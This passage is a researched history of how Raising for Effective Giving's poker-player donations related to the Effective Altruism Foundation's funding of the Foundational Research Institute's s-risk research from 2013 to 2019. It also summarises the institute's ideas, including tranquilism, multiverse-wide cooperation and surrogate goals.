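# Raising for Effective Giving and the funding of s-risk research at the Foundational Research Institute

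## Poker donors and a foundation concerned with suffering, 2013 to 2016

Raising for Effective Giving (REG) was a fundraising project that asked professional poker players to give part of their winnings to charity. The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) was a small research group that studied how to prevent extreme suffering in the far future, especially suffering that advanced artificial intelligence might cause. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a charity in Basel, ran both. EAF was part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, using evidence and arithmetic, how to do the most good with their money and time.

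FRI worked from suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give reducing suffering more weight than creating happiness. *Our Mission*, a statement Lukas Gloor wrote for FRI's website, explains the institute's view that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh suffering, least of all extreme suffering such as torture or severe depression. FRI came to concentrate on s-risks, or risks of astronomical suffering, in which the future contains far more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. REG's early public appeals were about other causes, mostly bed nets and deworming pills. Although REG and FRI had the same parent organization, it is hard to establish how much poker money also supported FRI.

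### Two projects under one roof

FRI is the older of the two organisations. On 11 July 2013 Brian Tomasik, an American essayist who then worked at Microsoft, opened a Facebook poll to name a new organisation for research on future suffering. Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* dates the founding to that month. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) says on its projects page that it founded the institute in 2013. The two accounts are compatible because Tomasik was a co-founder and worked with the Swiss group that later became EAF. He left Microsoft in October 2013 to concentrate on research.

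That group was GBS Switzerland, the local chapter of a German humanist foundation, together with a sister association, Effective Altruism Switzerland. According to the Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's *Effektiver Altruismus*, effective altruism began in the German-speaking countries as a joint project of the German and Swiss organisations, and the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) grew out of the Swiss one. EAF took over GBS Switzerland's activities and funds only in November 2015, so for earlier years "EAF" refers to its predecessors. They had little to spend on FRI at first. According to EAF's transparency page, about 70% of expenses in 2013 were grants to other organisations and about 25% went to Sentience Politics, a think tank for animals, which left about 5% for everything else.

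REG grew out of a difficulty in promoting effective altruism to the public, as Goldstein (2014) reported for the American broadcaster NPR in *Poker Players Use Science To Effectively Give To Charities*. Adriano Mannino, a Swiss philosopher, had been urging people to give to the charities that reduce the most suffering. This meant ranking charities, and some newspapers objected that all altruism deserves equal praise. Mannino needed people with money who did not mind a ranking. Liv Boeree, a professional poker player who had once won a $1.6 million prize, had been asking with other players what their careers contributed to the world. Mutual friends put the two in touch, and Boeree went to Switzerland for dinner and recalled being "completely sold".

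Boeree, fellow professionals Igor Kurganov and Philipp Gruissem, and GBS Switzerland launched REG in July 2014 at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas. The EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving* also lists the player Stefan Huber as a founder but omits GBS Switzerland, which makes REG look more like a players' initiative than it was. REG was a project of GBS Switzerland from the start and had a line in its accounts.

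### The pledge and the argument for it

Members promised at least 2% of their winnings. The charity evaluator GiveWell described this as a share of gross winnings, and reported REG's estimate that 2% of gross generally came to 5–10% of net income. The pledge is a much larger share of net income because tournament players pay entry fees and travel costs out of their gross winnings, including for events where they win nothing.

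REG made its case to players in their own vocabulary. The expected value (EV) of a decision is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability, and a good professional makes the play with the highest EV even though it will often lose. Someone used to thinking this way has less trouble than most people accepting that one charity can do a hundred times as much good as another.

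GBS Schweiz's *Helping people through poker* (2014), first published on REG's site, replies to the player Dan Colman. After winning the One Drop tournament, Colman had written that poker does harm because the losers lose more than the winners win, and many cannot afford it. REG agreed that poker does harm but argued that a professional's donations could outweigh it. If a given professional did not win, someone else would, so most of the harm would happen anyway, and the other winner would be less likely to donate. REG weighed the remaining harm against what donations could achieve, such as protecting 1,000 children from parasitic worms for $500 a year through a deworming charity. It also conceded that each additional successful professional makes the game a little more attractive to newcomers. The argument seems strongest for a player who gives away most of the winnings, but REG's pledge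 asked for 2%.

Martin Jacobson gave REG its best publicity in November 2014, when he won the World Series of Poker's Main Event, and $10 million, with a REG patch on one sleeve. He then donated $250,000 through REG, which was 2.5% of the prize and slightly over the minimum. GiveWell noted that the third-place finisher was also a member. Pledges on winnings produce irregular income, however. Boeree told Goldstein that the months since the launch had gone badly and had left her no poker winnings to give.

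### Where the money went

No source from these years lists FRI among REG's recommended charities. Goldstein mentions charities for deworming and for bed nets against malaria. GiveWell describes a mixture of its own recommendations and organisations associated with effective altruism, a category that could include FRI but also many others. REG's reply to Colman does not mention FRI, AI or the far future. It ends with the unnecessary suffering that people are experiencing now. FRI's founders shared the goal of reducing that suffering, but nearly any donor would accept it.

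The connection between REG and FRI was public and easy to find in the publications of their parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). *Our plans for 2017* lists the two one after the other as EAF projects and plainly describes FRI's work on "suffering-focused AI safety". Neither NPR's broadcast nor the reply to Colman establishes whether REG's staff mentioned the connection when they advised individual players.

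*My Cause Selection* (Michael Dickens, 2015) gives the most useful breakdown of REG's first year. Dickens, a donor who spent about 100 hours deciding where to give, added up the figures in REG's quarterly reports from July 2014 to June 2015.

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| GBS Switzerland, REG's parent | $178,000 |
| Charities promoting vegetarianism and meat reduction | $100,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $53,000 |
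| "Speculative" groups, including Animal Ethics and the Nonhuman Rights Project | $45,000 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | $25,000 |
| Other, mostly poverty charities that GiveWell recommends | $216,000 |
| Total | $617,000 |

Dickens did not list FRI separately. Donations to it could be included in the money for GBS Switzerland, or conceivably in the money for the "speculative" groups, which Dickens did not list in full. MIRI, a Californian group that works on making advanced AI safe, is listed separately, but counting donations to it as s-risk funding would be a mistake because its main concern was an AI that wipes out humanity or wastes its future.

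The parent was the largest named recipient, with 29% of the total, and could spend that money on any of its projects unless the donor had said otherwise. The Effective Altruism Foundation's transparency page lists CHF 29,204 in 2014 for research that GBS Switzerland carried out with FRI, or 3.7% of total spending. For 2015 it lists CHF 72,261 for FRI, or 6.5%. REG itself cost CHF 47,812 in 2014 and CHF 75,166 in 2015, and grants to outside organisations took more than 60% of spending in both years. The research and FRI lines add up to about CHF 101,000 over the two years, from donors of every kind, at a time when a franc was worth slightly more than a dollar. REG recorded $178,000 for the parent in just twelve of those months, so some of the poker money must have paid for other projects or stayed in reserve.

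FRI's position changed in 2016, when EAF's board assigned it CHF 438,622, almost exactly half of the CHF 877,918 that EAF received in unrestricted donations that year. Donations restricted to FRI came to only CHF 52,394. REG, by contrast, received more from restricted gifts (CHF 134,621) than from unrestricted funds (CHF 69,073). FRI therefore depended mainly on the board's discretion and on people who gave EAF unrestricted money, whether or not they had s-risks in mind. How many of these donors played poker is unknown. EAF's breakdown sorts gifts by project and restriction, not by the donor's occupation, and gives no figure for poker money that reached FRI.

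Even a restricted gift could help FRI indirectly. In its plans for 2017, EAF promised to allocate restricted donations as the donor wished, but added that it might shift the resources this freed up to other projects. For example, if a donor restricted CHF 1,000 to REG, the board could move CHF 1,000 of general money from REG's budget to another project. EAF expected to put most of its unrestricted donations for 2017 into outreach and FRI. Such shifts are ordinary in a shared budget, and EAF was open about them, but they make money for REG and money for FRI less separate than the accounts suggest.

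Most of the money EAF raised for outside charities still went to fighting poverty. From January to September 2016, by its own count, EAF raised $586,400 across all its fundraising, including REG: $409,550 for poverty, $90,200 for animals, $82,450 for AI safety and $4,200 for outreach.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) retroactively removed donations to REG or to EAF itself from REG's totals for 2014 and 2015, as it explained in an endnote to its *Review of fundraising activities of EAF in 2018* (2019). The revised totals better measure the money raised for other charities, but they leave out the $178,000, which would include any poker money that reached FRI through the parent organization.

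### A donor's assessment of REG

In September 2015, Dickens decided to give a whole year's donations to REG rather than FRI. He thought FRI might be the best choice, but the only activity he could see was publishing essays, and he wrote that he would consider it more seriously if it were more open about how it used its funds. He grouped it with Animal Ethics as an organisation that spread concern for wild animals. That was a fair description of how FRI looked from outside at the time; its paper on reducing risks of astronomical suffering came a year later.

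Dickens started from REG's fundraising ratio, which he gave as $10 raised for every $1 spent in 2014. He thought some recipients were far better than others, so he discounted each dollar by where it went. In one version, which put AI safety first, he counted a dollar to MIRI in full, a dollar to GBS Switzerland as 20 cents, and a dollar to the poverty charities as 10 cents. In the other, which put animals first, he counted a dollar to Animal Charity Evaluators in full and a dollar to MIRI as 20 cents. Every $10 spent on REG produced about $16 of weighted donations in the first version and $15 in the second. Dickens was unsure whether AI or animals mattered more, so he liked that REG seemed to beat a direct gift either way.

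The margin is thinner than it looks. Dickens compared the weighted ratio of roughly 1.5 to 1 with the 10 to 1 for 2014, but his table and his estimate of $100,000 in expenses give an unweighted ratio of about 6 to 1 for the full year. He wrote that he would probably not donate if the ratio fell to 5 to 1 without more money for far-future charities. The AI version also depends on MIRI's $53,000, all of which arrived in a single quarter. Without that money, the weighted ratio drops to about 1.03. If GBS Switzerland is given no weight, the ratio is 1.2.

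He was more confident that REG's donations were counterfactual, meaning that the players would otherwise have given nothing or much weaker charities would have received the money. Most of the players had no earlier contact with effective altruism. His view seems right for the typical member, though EAF conceded in its 2018 review that some donors would probably have found effective giving without REG.

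Dickens had the least evidence on how far REG could grow. He expected diminishing returns at some point, did not know how many suitable poker players there were, and guessed that REG could use another $100,000 a year. Other effective altruists questioned him about this, and one had heard second-hand that people inside the organisation considered the existing staff, about one and a half full-time posts, sufficient.

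REG's staff answered that they had about six months of reserves and wanted twelve. They had turned away a marketing specialist with ten years in the poker industry because they lacked the money, and they also wanted someone to organise charity tournaments and partnerships. Tobias Pulver of REG told Dickens that about 70% of high-earning players had already heard of the project. This could mean that REG had few potential members left to reach, but Pulver was optimistic. He thought many of those players had had only slight contact with REG and that personal conversation persuaded people to join. Dickens accepted part of this, but would not have been surprised if returns fell quickly once REG had roughly doubled in size.

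REG's other answer was to expand beyond poker. It was about to start a version for daily fantasy sports, in which players pick teams of real athletes and compete for cash, and it had ideas for gaming and tennis. New York soon declared fantasy sports illegal gambling. Dickens estimated the damage to REG's prospects at 4%, using numbers he said he had made up. At the end of 2016, EAF's plans for REG listed financial trading and corporate giving as the new fields to try and did not mention fantasy sports. The plans set a target of more than half a million euros for the coming year.

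## What the Foundational Research Institute studied, 2013 to 2019

Brian Tomasik gave FRI its subject in 2013 with an essay on how the far future could contain astronomical amounts of suffering. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor built on the idea to argue for action in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), now a Center on Long-Term Risk publication. Max Daniel presented a plainer version for newcomers in *S-risks* (2017), a talk he gave for FRI at a conference in Boston.

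### Why s-risks might come first

Althaus and Gloor thought that discussions of the long-term future, which mostly focused on extinction and utopia, left out much of what matters to someone who cares about suffering. Humanity could survive and still cause suffering on a vast scale. If an AI wiped humanity out, what it did afterwards could range from harmless to horrific. They gave the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. The happy would outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one, so the event would hardly count as ruining humanity's prospects, but it would still create roughly a hundred trillion sufferers for every human who has ever lived.

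Numbers this large depend on a civilisation or an AI spreading through space. Althaus and Gloor expected almost any powerful AI to try this, because more territory means more resources for whatever goal it has. The numbers also depend on minds that run on computers. Daniel illustrated such minds with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, in which an operator wants a digital copy of a woman to run a household. The copy refuses, so he makes her experience months of solitary confinement in what is a few seconds for him. Software is easy to copy, so a great many minds could suffer this way at once.

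Daniel acknowledged that philosophers disagree about whether a program could suffer, but said that most current theories of mind allow it in principle. Mike Johnson, a consciousness researcher, criticized FRI on this question in 2017. He objected to functionalism, the view that a mind consists in what its parts do, not what they are made of. Johnson argued that functionalism offers no precise way to settle whether a given system suffers, so researchers who disagree have nothing to measure. Tomasik, whose essays were closest to the view Johnson criticized, accepted that suffering has no sharp boundary and thought people could care about it anyway. That seems a fair answer for much of FRI's practical work, since preventing threats between AI systems is useful on many theories of consciousness. It works less well for FRI's estimates of scale, because most of the astronomical numbers no longer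 apply if digital minds cannot suffer, and FRI never settled whether they can.

Deliberate cruelty played a fairly small part in Daniel's argument. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would build an AI whose final goal was suffering, and he worried more about accidents. The first sentient programs might be unable to communicate, so their makers could hurt them without noticing. An AI with a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, might simulate conscious beings for research or use something like pain to control its worker programs. Daniel also thought conflict could lead to suffering. An agent that wants resources may threaten to cause suffering because its opponent cares about suffering, and the threat can end badly even if neither side is sadistic. He cited most wars and factory farming as examples of mass suffering without evil intent.

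Althaus and Gloor emphasize that s-risks could come about in many ways. Each scenario may be improbable while the chance that at least one of them happens is fairly high. Suppose there are ten independent scenarios, each with a 1% chance. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. But the real scenarios are not independent, because nearly all of them require digital minds that can suffer, and many require a powerful AI that is indifferent to those minds. If those shared conditions had only a 5% chance of holding, the combined chance of the scenarios that depend on them could not exceed 5%, however many there were. The argument is therefore a reason not to dismiss s-risks because one scenario sounds far-fetched, but it doesn't establish how probable they are.

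FRI also thought the work was tractable. Althaus and Gloor compared creating an excellent future to hitting a bull's-eye, and suggested that steering away from the worst outcomes takes less precision. Daniel gave the toy example of an AI that shuts down by default after 1,000 years, which would do little to prevent extinction but would rule out suffering that lasts for millions of years. He claimed only that s-risks were "at least minimally tractable" and said that FRI had probably not yet found the best ways to reduce them.

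Daniel considered s-risks neglected, since he knew of no other organisation in effective altruism that explicitly focused on them. But he credited MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with work that incidentally reduced s-risks.

### What a factor of 100 implies

The Effective Altruism Foundation estimated in *Donation Recommendations 2018* (2018) that very bad futures were about 100 times less likely than very good ones. It gave no calculation, but readers can use the figure to work out what else someone must believe to prioritize s-risks.

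Suppose a very good future has a 50% chance and a very bad one is a hundredth as likely, at 0.5%. Suppose also that the good future would contain one unit of happiness and the bad one an equal amount of suffering. If an extra $1 million spent on preventing extinction raises the chance of the good future by a thousandth, from 50% to 50.05%, the expected gain is 0.0005 units. If $1 million spent on s-risks cuts the chance of the bad future by a thousandth, from 0.5% to 0.4995%, the expected gain is 0.000005 units, a hundredth as much.

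The weight a donor gives to suffering changes the comparison, as do the state and difficulty of each field:

| Further assumption | Weight on suffering at which s-risks draw level |
|---|---|
| A dollar goes equally far in both fields | 100 |
| Extinction work already has 50 times the money, so a dollar goes 50 times further on s-risks | 2 |
| The same, but s-risks are also ten times harder to reduce | 20 |

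A weight of 2 means that preventing one unit of suffering counts as much as creating two units of happiness. Many people would accept a weight of 2, but far fewer would accept 100. EAF's estimate is therefore compatible with its priority, but it makes that priority depend heavily on neglectedness and tractability, which nobody had measured.

The estimate also doesn't fit well with FRI's earlier statements. Daniel had said that s-risks were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, and *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) called the two comparable in severity and probability. If very good futures have a 50% chance and AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction (both assumed), a factor of 100 gives very bad futures a 0.5% chance, which makes extinction 20 times more likely.

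EAF agreed with the optimists that very good futures are more likely, and cited reasons from Ben West, an effective altruist, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. EAF and the optimists disagreed about how much more likely. Althaus and Gloor reported that some notable effective altruists had privately put the ratio of future happiness to future suffering at a million to one. At that ratio, the weight of 2 in the table becomes 20,000.

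FRI cited factory farming against the common optimistic argument that nearly everyone prefers happiness to suffering and that technology has so far improved welfare. Gloor observed in the institute's mission statement that attitudes to animals have improved greatly since the Middle Ages, yet people now harm vastly more of them. Althaus and Gloor added that a ratio as extreme as a million to one would need enormous evidence, given how little anyone knows about the far future, which seems right. They also suspected optimists of wishful thinking, but that suspicion is harder to use as evidence because people who have chosen to spend their careers on suffering may be biased too.

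Althaus and Gloor acknowledged in a footnote that an indifferent AI might also create happy minds by accident. Part of their answer was that anyone who gives suffering somewhat more weight than happiness will still expect a net loss, but this makes the forecast depend on an ethical judgment.

The weight a person gives suffering also affects how they should value preventing extinction. Althaus and Gloor compared preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures, some of them terrible. If every 100 good tickets come with one equally large bad one, a person who gives suffering more than 100 times as much weight as happiness should not want the bundle. Althaus and Gloor still recommended cooperating with efforts to save humanity rather than opposing them, with s-risk researchers working on what could go wrong if humanity survives.

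### Tranquilism and the weight of suffering

FRI used thought experiments to argue for giving high weight to reducing suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) describes a visitor who could create a million happy beings on an empty planet or make the 1,000 miserable inhabitants of another planet happy. Many people would go to the inhabited planet first, which suggests that they care more about relieving misery than about adding happy lives.

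Gloor (2017), in *Tranquilism*, offered a theory that would explain this intuition. Hedonists rank experiences from bad through neutral to good, so more pleasure is always better. Gloor's scale has no positive half. An experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if it contains no craving, meaning a felt need for the present experience to change. The stronger the craving, the worse the experience. Pleasure is useful because it drives out cravings, but deep contentment and dreamless sleep are just as good.

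Gloor asked readers to imagine lying comfortably in bed at three in the morning. If they walked for a minute through the cold, they could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of their lives, but they would remember nothing afterwards. A hedonist would have a reason to get up, but Gloor thought it perfectly fine to stay in bed, because nothing about the experience of lying there needs fixing. Someone might still go because experiencing a lot of pleasure is one of their goals in life, but he treated goals as separate from how good an experience is in itself.

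The obvious objection is that the birth of a child or a reunion after years apart seems far better than lying contentedly in bed. Gloor replied that much of the appeal of these moments comes from their meaning within a whole life, and that they would be much less appealing if they rested on false memories. This explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it, since people also value pleasures that mean very little. He conceded that introspection varies, and that people often driven by happy anticipation may find the theory less convincing.

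Taken alone, tranquilism would make the weight in the previous example infinite, because extra happiness for people who are already content adds nothing. It also implies that an empty world is in one sense better than one with many happy beings and a few who suffer. EAF acknowledged that many people, including the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Neil Sinhababu, reject the priority of suffering. Gloor noted that several philosophers dismiss the empty-world conclusion outright. He replied that every theory of population ethics has some counterintuitive results, and that tranquilism describes only well-being, so other moral reasons can override it. For instance, the goals of living people count against killing them. But this reason applies only to people who already exist. It doesn't address the objection that the loss of trillions of happy future lives is itself a tragedy, and that loss is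 most of the reason longtermists consider extinction so important.

### Cooperating with strangers in other universes

FRI's values were unusual, so it had a practical interest in how people with different values should treat each other. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) extended this question to agents elsewhere in the multiverse.

Oesterheld began with a game adapted from one by the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each choose, in secret, to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives every other player $2, and defecting gives the defector $5. Each player gets $38 if all cooperate, compared with $5 if all defect. But whatever the others do, a player gains $5 by defecting, so under standard game theory each player should defect. Oesterheld argued for cooperating, because a player's decision to cooperate is evidence that similar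 players will too. If it raises the probability that each of the other 19 cooperates by more than about 13 percentage points (5 divided by 38), the expected gain exceeds the $5 given up by not defecting.

Oesterheld then supposed that the universe, or a collection of universes, is big enough to contain many distant beings who reason as we do but want different things. Someone who cares only about suffering might live where little of it remains. One more unit of effort there could do 1 unit of good by that person's own values, or 100 by the values of distant beings who prize art and flourishing. One of those beings may face the reverse choice, in a world full of interesting things where suffering is neglected. If their decisions correlate, both do better by their own values when each helps the other's cause, even though they can never communicate.

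Oesterheld recommended moral pluralism, cooperation on Earth, and above all making sure that future AI systems reason well about such problems. This gave FRI another reason not to work against people who hope for a large and happy future. The argument has several weaknesses. Anyone who counts only the effects of a choice will still defect, the correlation with distant beings may be tiny, and we can mostly only guess at their values. Oesterheld called the central claim "extraordinary" and said many of his questions needed much more research.

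In its plans for 2018, EAF called the idea a crucial consideration for effective altruists but thought FRI had already done most of the easy work on it. Researchers have since renamed it evidential cooperation in large worlds, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the topic says it is not a current priority.

### Fail-safe AI and threats against harmless targets

FRI's work on AI design was closer to ordinary AI safety. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) proposed that researchers identify the futures they least want and steer AI development away from them. He called such measures fail-safe because they should limit the damage even if nobody manages to give an AI the right goals. Gloor argued that this might be much easier than getting everything right. The claim in the report's original subtitle that fail-safe measures "might be our top intervention" was later weakened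 to general support for them.

Surrogate goals became the best-developed example. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann, another FRI researcher, coined the name a year later. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggested giving an AI an extra, meaningless goal so that threats would target it instead of what the AI's owner cares about.

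Suppose an AI manages resources for an owner who cares about digital minds. A rival AI demands 10 units of those resources and threatens otherwise to cause suffering that the owner counts as a loss of 50. The owner's AI usually hands over the resources. But in 5% of cases the two sides misjudge each other, the owner's AI refuses, and the rival carries out the threat. Averaged over all cases, the suffering amounts to a loss of 2.5.

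Now the owner also programs the AI to treat the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact diameter as a loss of 50. The rival threatens to make the sphere instead. The AI gives in and refuses in the same cases as before, so the rival does no worse. But when bargaining breaks down, the rival makes a platinum sphere and nobody suffers. The owner still loses resources to extortion, since the scheme only makes failed bargaining harmless.

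If the AI minds the sphere less than the suffering, the rival will go back to the original threat, and if it minds the sphere more, it invites extra threats. The rival must also find the sphere about as easy to make as the suffering is to cause, and believe that the AI's concern is real. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann identified private information as a key obstacle because neither side is likely to know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other, so the designer cannot be sure of setting the right level of concern. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists Baumann's original post on the idea as a runner-up for the AI Alignment Prize.

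### A late agenda and unpublished work

By 2019 FRI had narrowed its main focus to conflict between AI systems. It thought strategic threats against altruistic values might be among the largest sources of expected suffering, and saw the Cold War as a precedent for how dangerous threats can be. At the end of 2019 FRI circulated a research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, with Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics, as its main author. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page dates the agenda to 2020.

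The agenda covered how many powerful AI systems there might be, whether attack would be easier than defence, and how AI systems could make credible promises. Commitment can help bargainers trust each other, but it can also start a race in which each side hurries to commit to a tough position first, and both end up bound to fight. One possible remedy came from program equilibrium, a branch of game theory in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. AI systems could perhaps inspect each other's intentions in this way, which humans cannot do. Oesterheld had already published on the subject in the journal *Theory and Decision*, as the EA Newsletter (2019) reported. The agenda also covered peaceful bargaining (including surrogate goals), experiments on existing machine-learning systems, and the people who would supervise AI negotiators.

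In its plans for 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation (2018) listed among its mistakes that it had not given enough priority to consolidating its internal research and publishing an agenda. It thought that doing so would probably have improved coordination inside and outside FRI. It also reported criticism that its research was often too long and broad, and that the presentation could make readers dismiss the ideas as absurd.

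The Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF's) *Annual Review 2017* lists an article by FRI's Kaj Sotala on the rapid development of superintelligence, in the journal *Physica Scripta*, and a book chapter on catastrophic AI risk. But several of FRI's most distinctive ideas appeared only on its own website or on researchers' blogs. Gloor labelled *Tranquilism* a draft that he hoped to improve for a philosophy journal. Some researchers also planned to leave for universities, and EAF presented these moves as a way to continue the work where academic fields already existed.

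In 2019 FRI circulated nine internal articles and working papers among participants in its workshops. EAF was satisfied with the drafts, but admitted at the end of the year that it had missed its goals for written research, whether for publication or for sharing with peers. It also said the team lacked a lead researcher with academic experience and management skills, and hoped Clifton would take the post in 2020.

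## How poker money could reach s-risk research, 2017 to 2019

From 2017 to 2019, a poker player's donation could reach s-risk research in three ways. The player could give through REG and ask for the money to go to FRI, give to EAF without restrictions and let it choose the project, or give to the REG Fund, which supported researchers outside EAF. EAF renamed the REG Fund the EAF Fund in 2018.

### Gifts for FRI

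The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) accepted gifts earmarked for FRI until late 2018, but the poker donations it publicised went to other organisations or had no stated recipient. EAF reported in its review of 2017 that PokerStars had given about $230,000 to MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as part of a partnership with REG. 888poker gave $90,000 to charities that GiveWell recommends. Boeree and Kurganov won a team event at the World Series of Poker and gave away half of their $273,964 prize. Ben Pollak finished third in the Main Event and gave $105,000.

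The best sign that FRI received little this way comes from an outside funder, EA Funds. In *November 2018* (2018), the managers of its grant fund for effective altruist organisations announced $10,000 for REG and reported that it had raised $6.5 million since 2014. Of this, 99% had gone to charities recommended by GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators, or to grantees of the foundation Open Philanthropy. EAF did not receive its own Open Philanthropy grant until 2019, so any gifts to FRI within that total would have to fit into the other 1%, about $65,000. The total may also exclude gifts to FRI, since EAF described REG's totals as money for *other* charities. Poker money could reach FRI this way, probably in small amounts, but the totals can't rule out a large private gift.

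### Unrestricted gifts and a shared budget

An unrestricted gift had a better chance of paying for FRI's work. In its plans for 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation expected to use such gifts mostly for community building, FRI or new projects. Fundraising would get some only if its shortfall turned out larger than expected. The provisional budget was as follows:

| Project | Budget (CHF) | Reserves (months) | Funding gap (CHF) |
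|---|---|---|---|
| FRI | 318,188 | 16 | 60,000 |
| Community building | 268,571 | 11 | 160,000 |
| Fundraising, including REG | 229,664 | 11 | 130,000 |
| Wild-Animal Suffering Research | 137,257 | 1 | 160,000 |
| Total | 953,679 | 11 | 510,000 |

FRI had the largest budget, a third of the total, but the smallest funding gap. If EAF had split new unrestricted money between community building and FRI in proportion to their gaps, FRI would have received about 27% of it. EAF set no such rule, and the two projects overlapped anyway. Community staff planned to run s-risk workshops with FRI and counted it as a success when someone decided to earn money to fund s-risk work.

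The CHF 229,664 for fundraising covered REG as well as advice to wealthy donors and a service that let people in five countries deduct gifts to foreign charities from their taxes.

All these projects shared an operations team, and their staff worked from one Berlin office or remotely. EAF told donors that because of this overlap, earmarking "may not always make a counterfactual difference", though it often would. Earmarking was most likely to matter for activities that EAF would cut first if money ran short, such as processing tax-deductible gifts. By the same reasoning, it probably mattered less for FRI, because EAF already meant to spend unrestricted money there. The wild-animal project was the only one funded entirely by earmarked gifts.

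In its plans for 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation (2018) announced that donors could no longer earmark gifts for REG or FRI, though it might make exceptions for large gifts. It had already stopped tracking expenses by project in 2018. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, FRI's finances have been part of "EAF core" since 2018. From then on, an ordinary donor who wanted to support only REG was also supporting FRI.

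The $10,000 from EA Funds is a small example of the difficulty. EA Funds paid it on 30 November 2018, days before the announcement, for REG to expand its advice to wealthy donors. EAF then dropped its plans for this advice and put more effort into research. It is unclear what the $10,000 paid for instead.

It is also unclear whether poker players provided very little of EAF's unrestricted money or a great deal of it. EAF relied on "a very small number of donors" for 80% of its funding, and its 2019 budget was $925,000. If one of those donors was a professional player, that player could have been funding a large part of FRI.

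### The REG Fund becomes the EAF Fund

The fund has a much clearer record, because the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* page lists each grant's date, purpose and approving managers. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) promised never to use the fund for its own work, so poker money that went into it could not pay FRI's researchers. EAF might, however, commit part of its own budget to the fund, and it said it would "very strongly consider" adding any reserves beyond 24 months of expenses. At the end of 2018, its reserves covered 18 months.

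The fund made its first grant in September 2018, giving $26,000 to the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Most of it was for a survey of effective altruists' views on population ethics, and the rest for a survey of public attitudes to wild animal suffering. In November the fund paid $27,450 to free Daniel Kokotajlo, a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of North Carolina, from teaching for a year. He planned to study how AI systems might influence each other's decisions without any contact, a question close to Oesterheld's work on cooperation across the multiverse.

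On 27 November 2018 the fund held $68,638, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Launching the EAF Fund*, which forecast grants of $400,000 to $1.5 million in the first year. By late July 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (2019) had about $800,000 to offer in the fund's first open application round. It made six grants that year:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Arif Ahmed, Cambridge philosopher | A year free of teaching to research decision theory | $81,503 |
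| Tobias Pulver, formerly on EAF's staff | A master's degree, to move into AI governance | $63,456 |
| Wild Animal Initiative | Research on wild-animal welfare in the long term | $39,200 |
| Miles Tidmarsh and three colleagues | Modelling cooperation in races to build AI | $20,000 |
| Jaime Sevilla | A model of when actions are urgent | $12,147 |
| Riley Harris | Summer schools and conferences in economics | $5,000 |
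| Total | | $221,306 |

The total was little more than half the low end of the forecast, and some of it went to work only loosely related to s-risks. The managers wrote that wild-animal research did not contribute to the fund's main priorities, and that they approved the grant partly because so much money was available. They also did not consider Sevilla's project a priority for reducing s-risks. These two grants made up 23% of the year's total. Several of the others were meant to support a person's career more than a particular piece of research.

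The fund still had about $600,000 unspent in December 2019. EAF partly blamed its failure to hire a grants analyst, and it advised people interested in the fund to give to EAF instead. So by then the fund was short of people to find and assess projects, and another poker donation would have done little for outside research in the near term.

### Who paid for the matching challenge

When EAF launched the fund, it told donors that a matching challenge would double their gifts until 29 December 2018. The fund still used its old name, REG Fund, for the challenge. MIRI, which also took part, identified the challenge as the Double Up Drive. The poker professional Dan Smith started the drive with several fellow players, and REG administered it.

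The drive opened on 27 November with $940,000 to match gifts to eight charities working on present-day problems. A further $200,000, backed by the player Aaron Merchak, was for two organisations concerned with the far future. MIRI names these as itself and "REG", which almost certainly means the REG Fund. The totals match those in *Pro poker players are betting on good food*, where the Good Food Institute, one of the eight, announced a pool of $1,140,000 from four professional players for ten charities.

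The pool more than doubled in December. An anonymous sponsor added $150,000, and Tom Crowley added $1.127 million, half of what he had won at the DraftKings World Championship. The largest addition therefore came from fantasy sports, not poker. Donors used up the pool a day early, and Martin Crowley matched the gifts that arrived on the last day. The Effective Altruism Foundation counted a total of $5,437,174 from the drive, exactly half of it from the sponsors.

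The fund's share of this is harder to establish. MIRI reported that its donors had $229,000 matched, more than the $200,000 in the whole long-term pool at the start, so the pool's original size can't be used to estimate the fund's share. The fund's balance grew by roughly $731,000 between the day the drive opened and late July 2019. Jonas Vollmer, EAF's co-director and one of the fund's managers, expected donations from individual effective altruists, from poker professionals through the challenge, and perhaps from other large donors. Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to EAF was also partly for grantmaking.

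If the whole increase had come through the drive, the sponsors would have provided half, about $366,000, and the donors they matched, who could have had any occupation, would have provided the rest. The sponsors probably gave less than that, since the fund had other donors. Poker players clearly mattered to the fund, but neither its launch announcement nor its call for applications gives a separate figure for their donations.

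### REG's totals for 2017 and 2018

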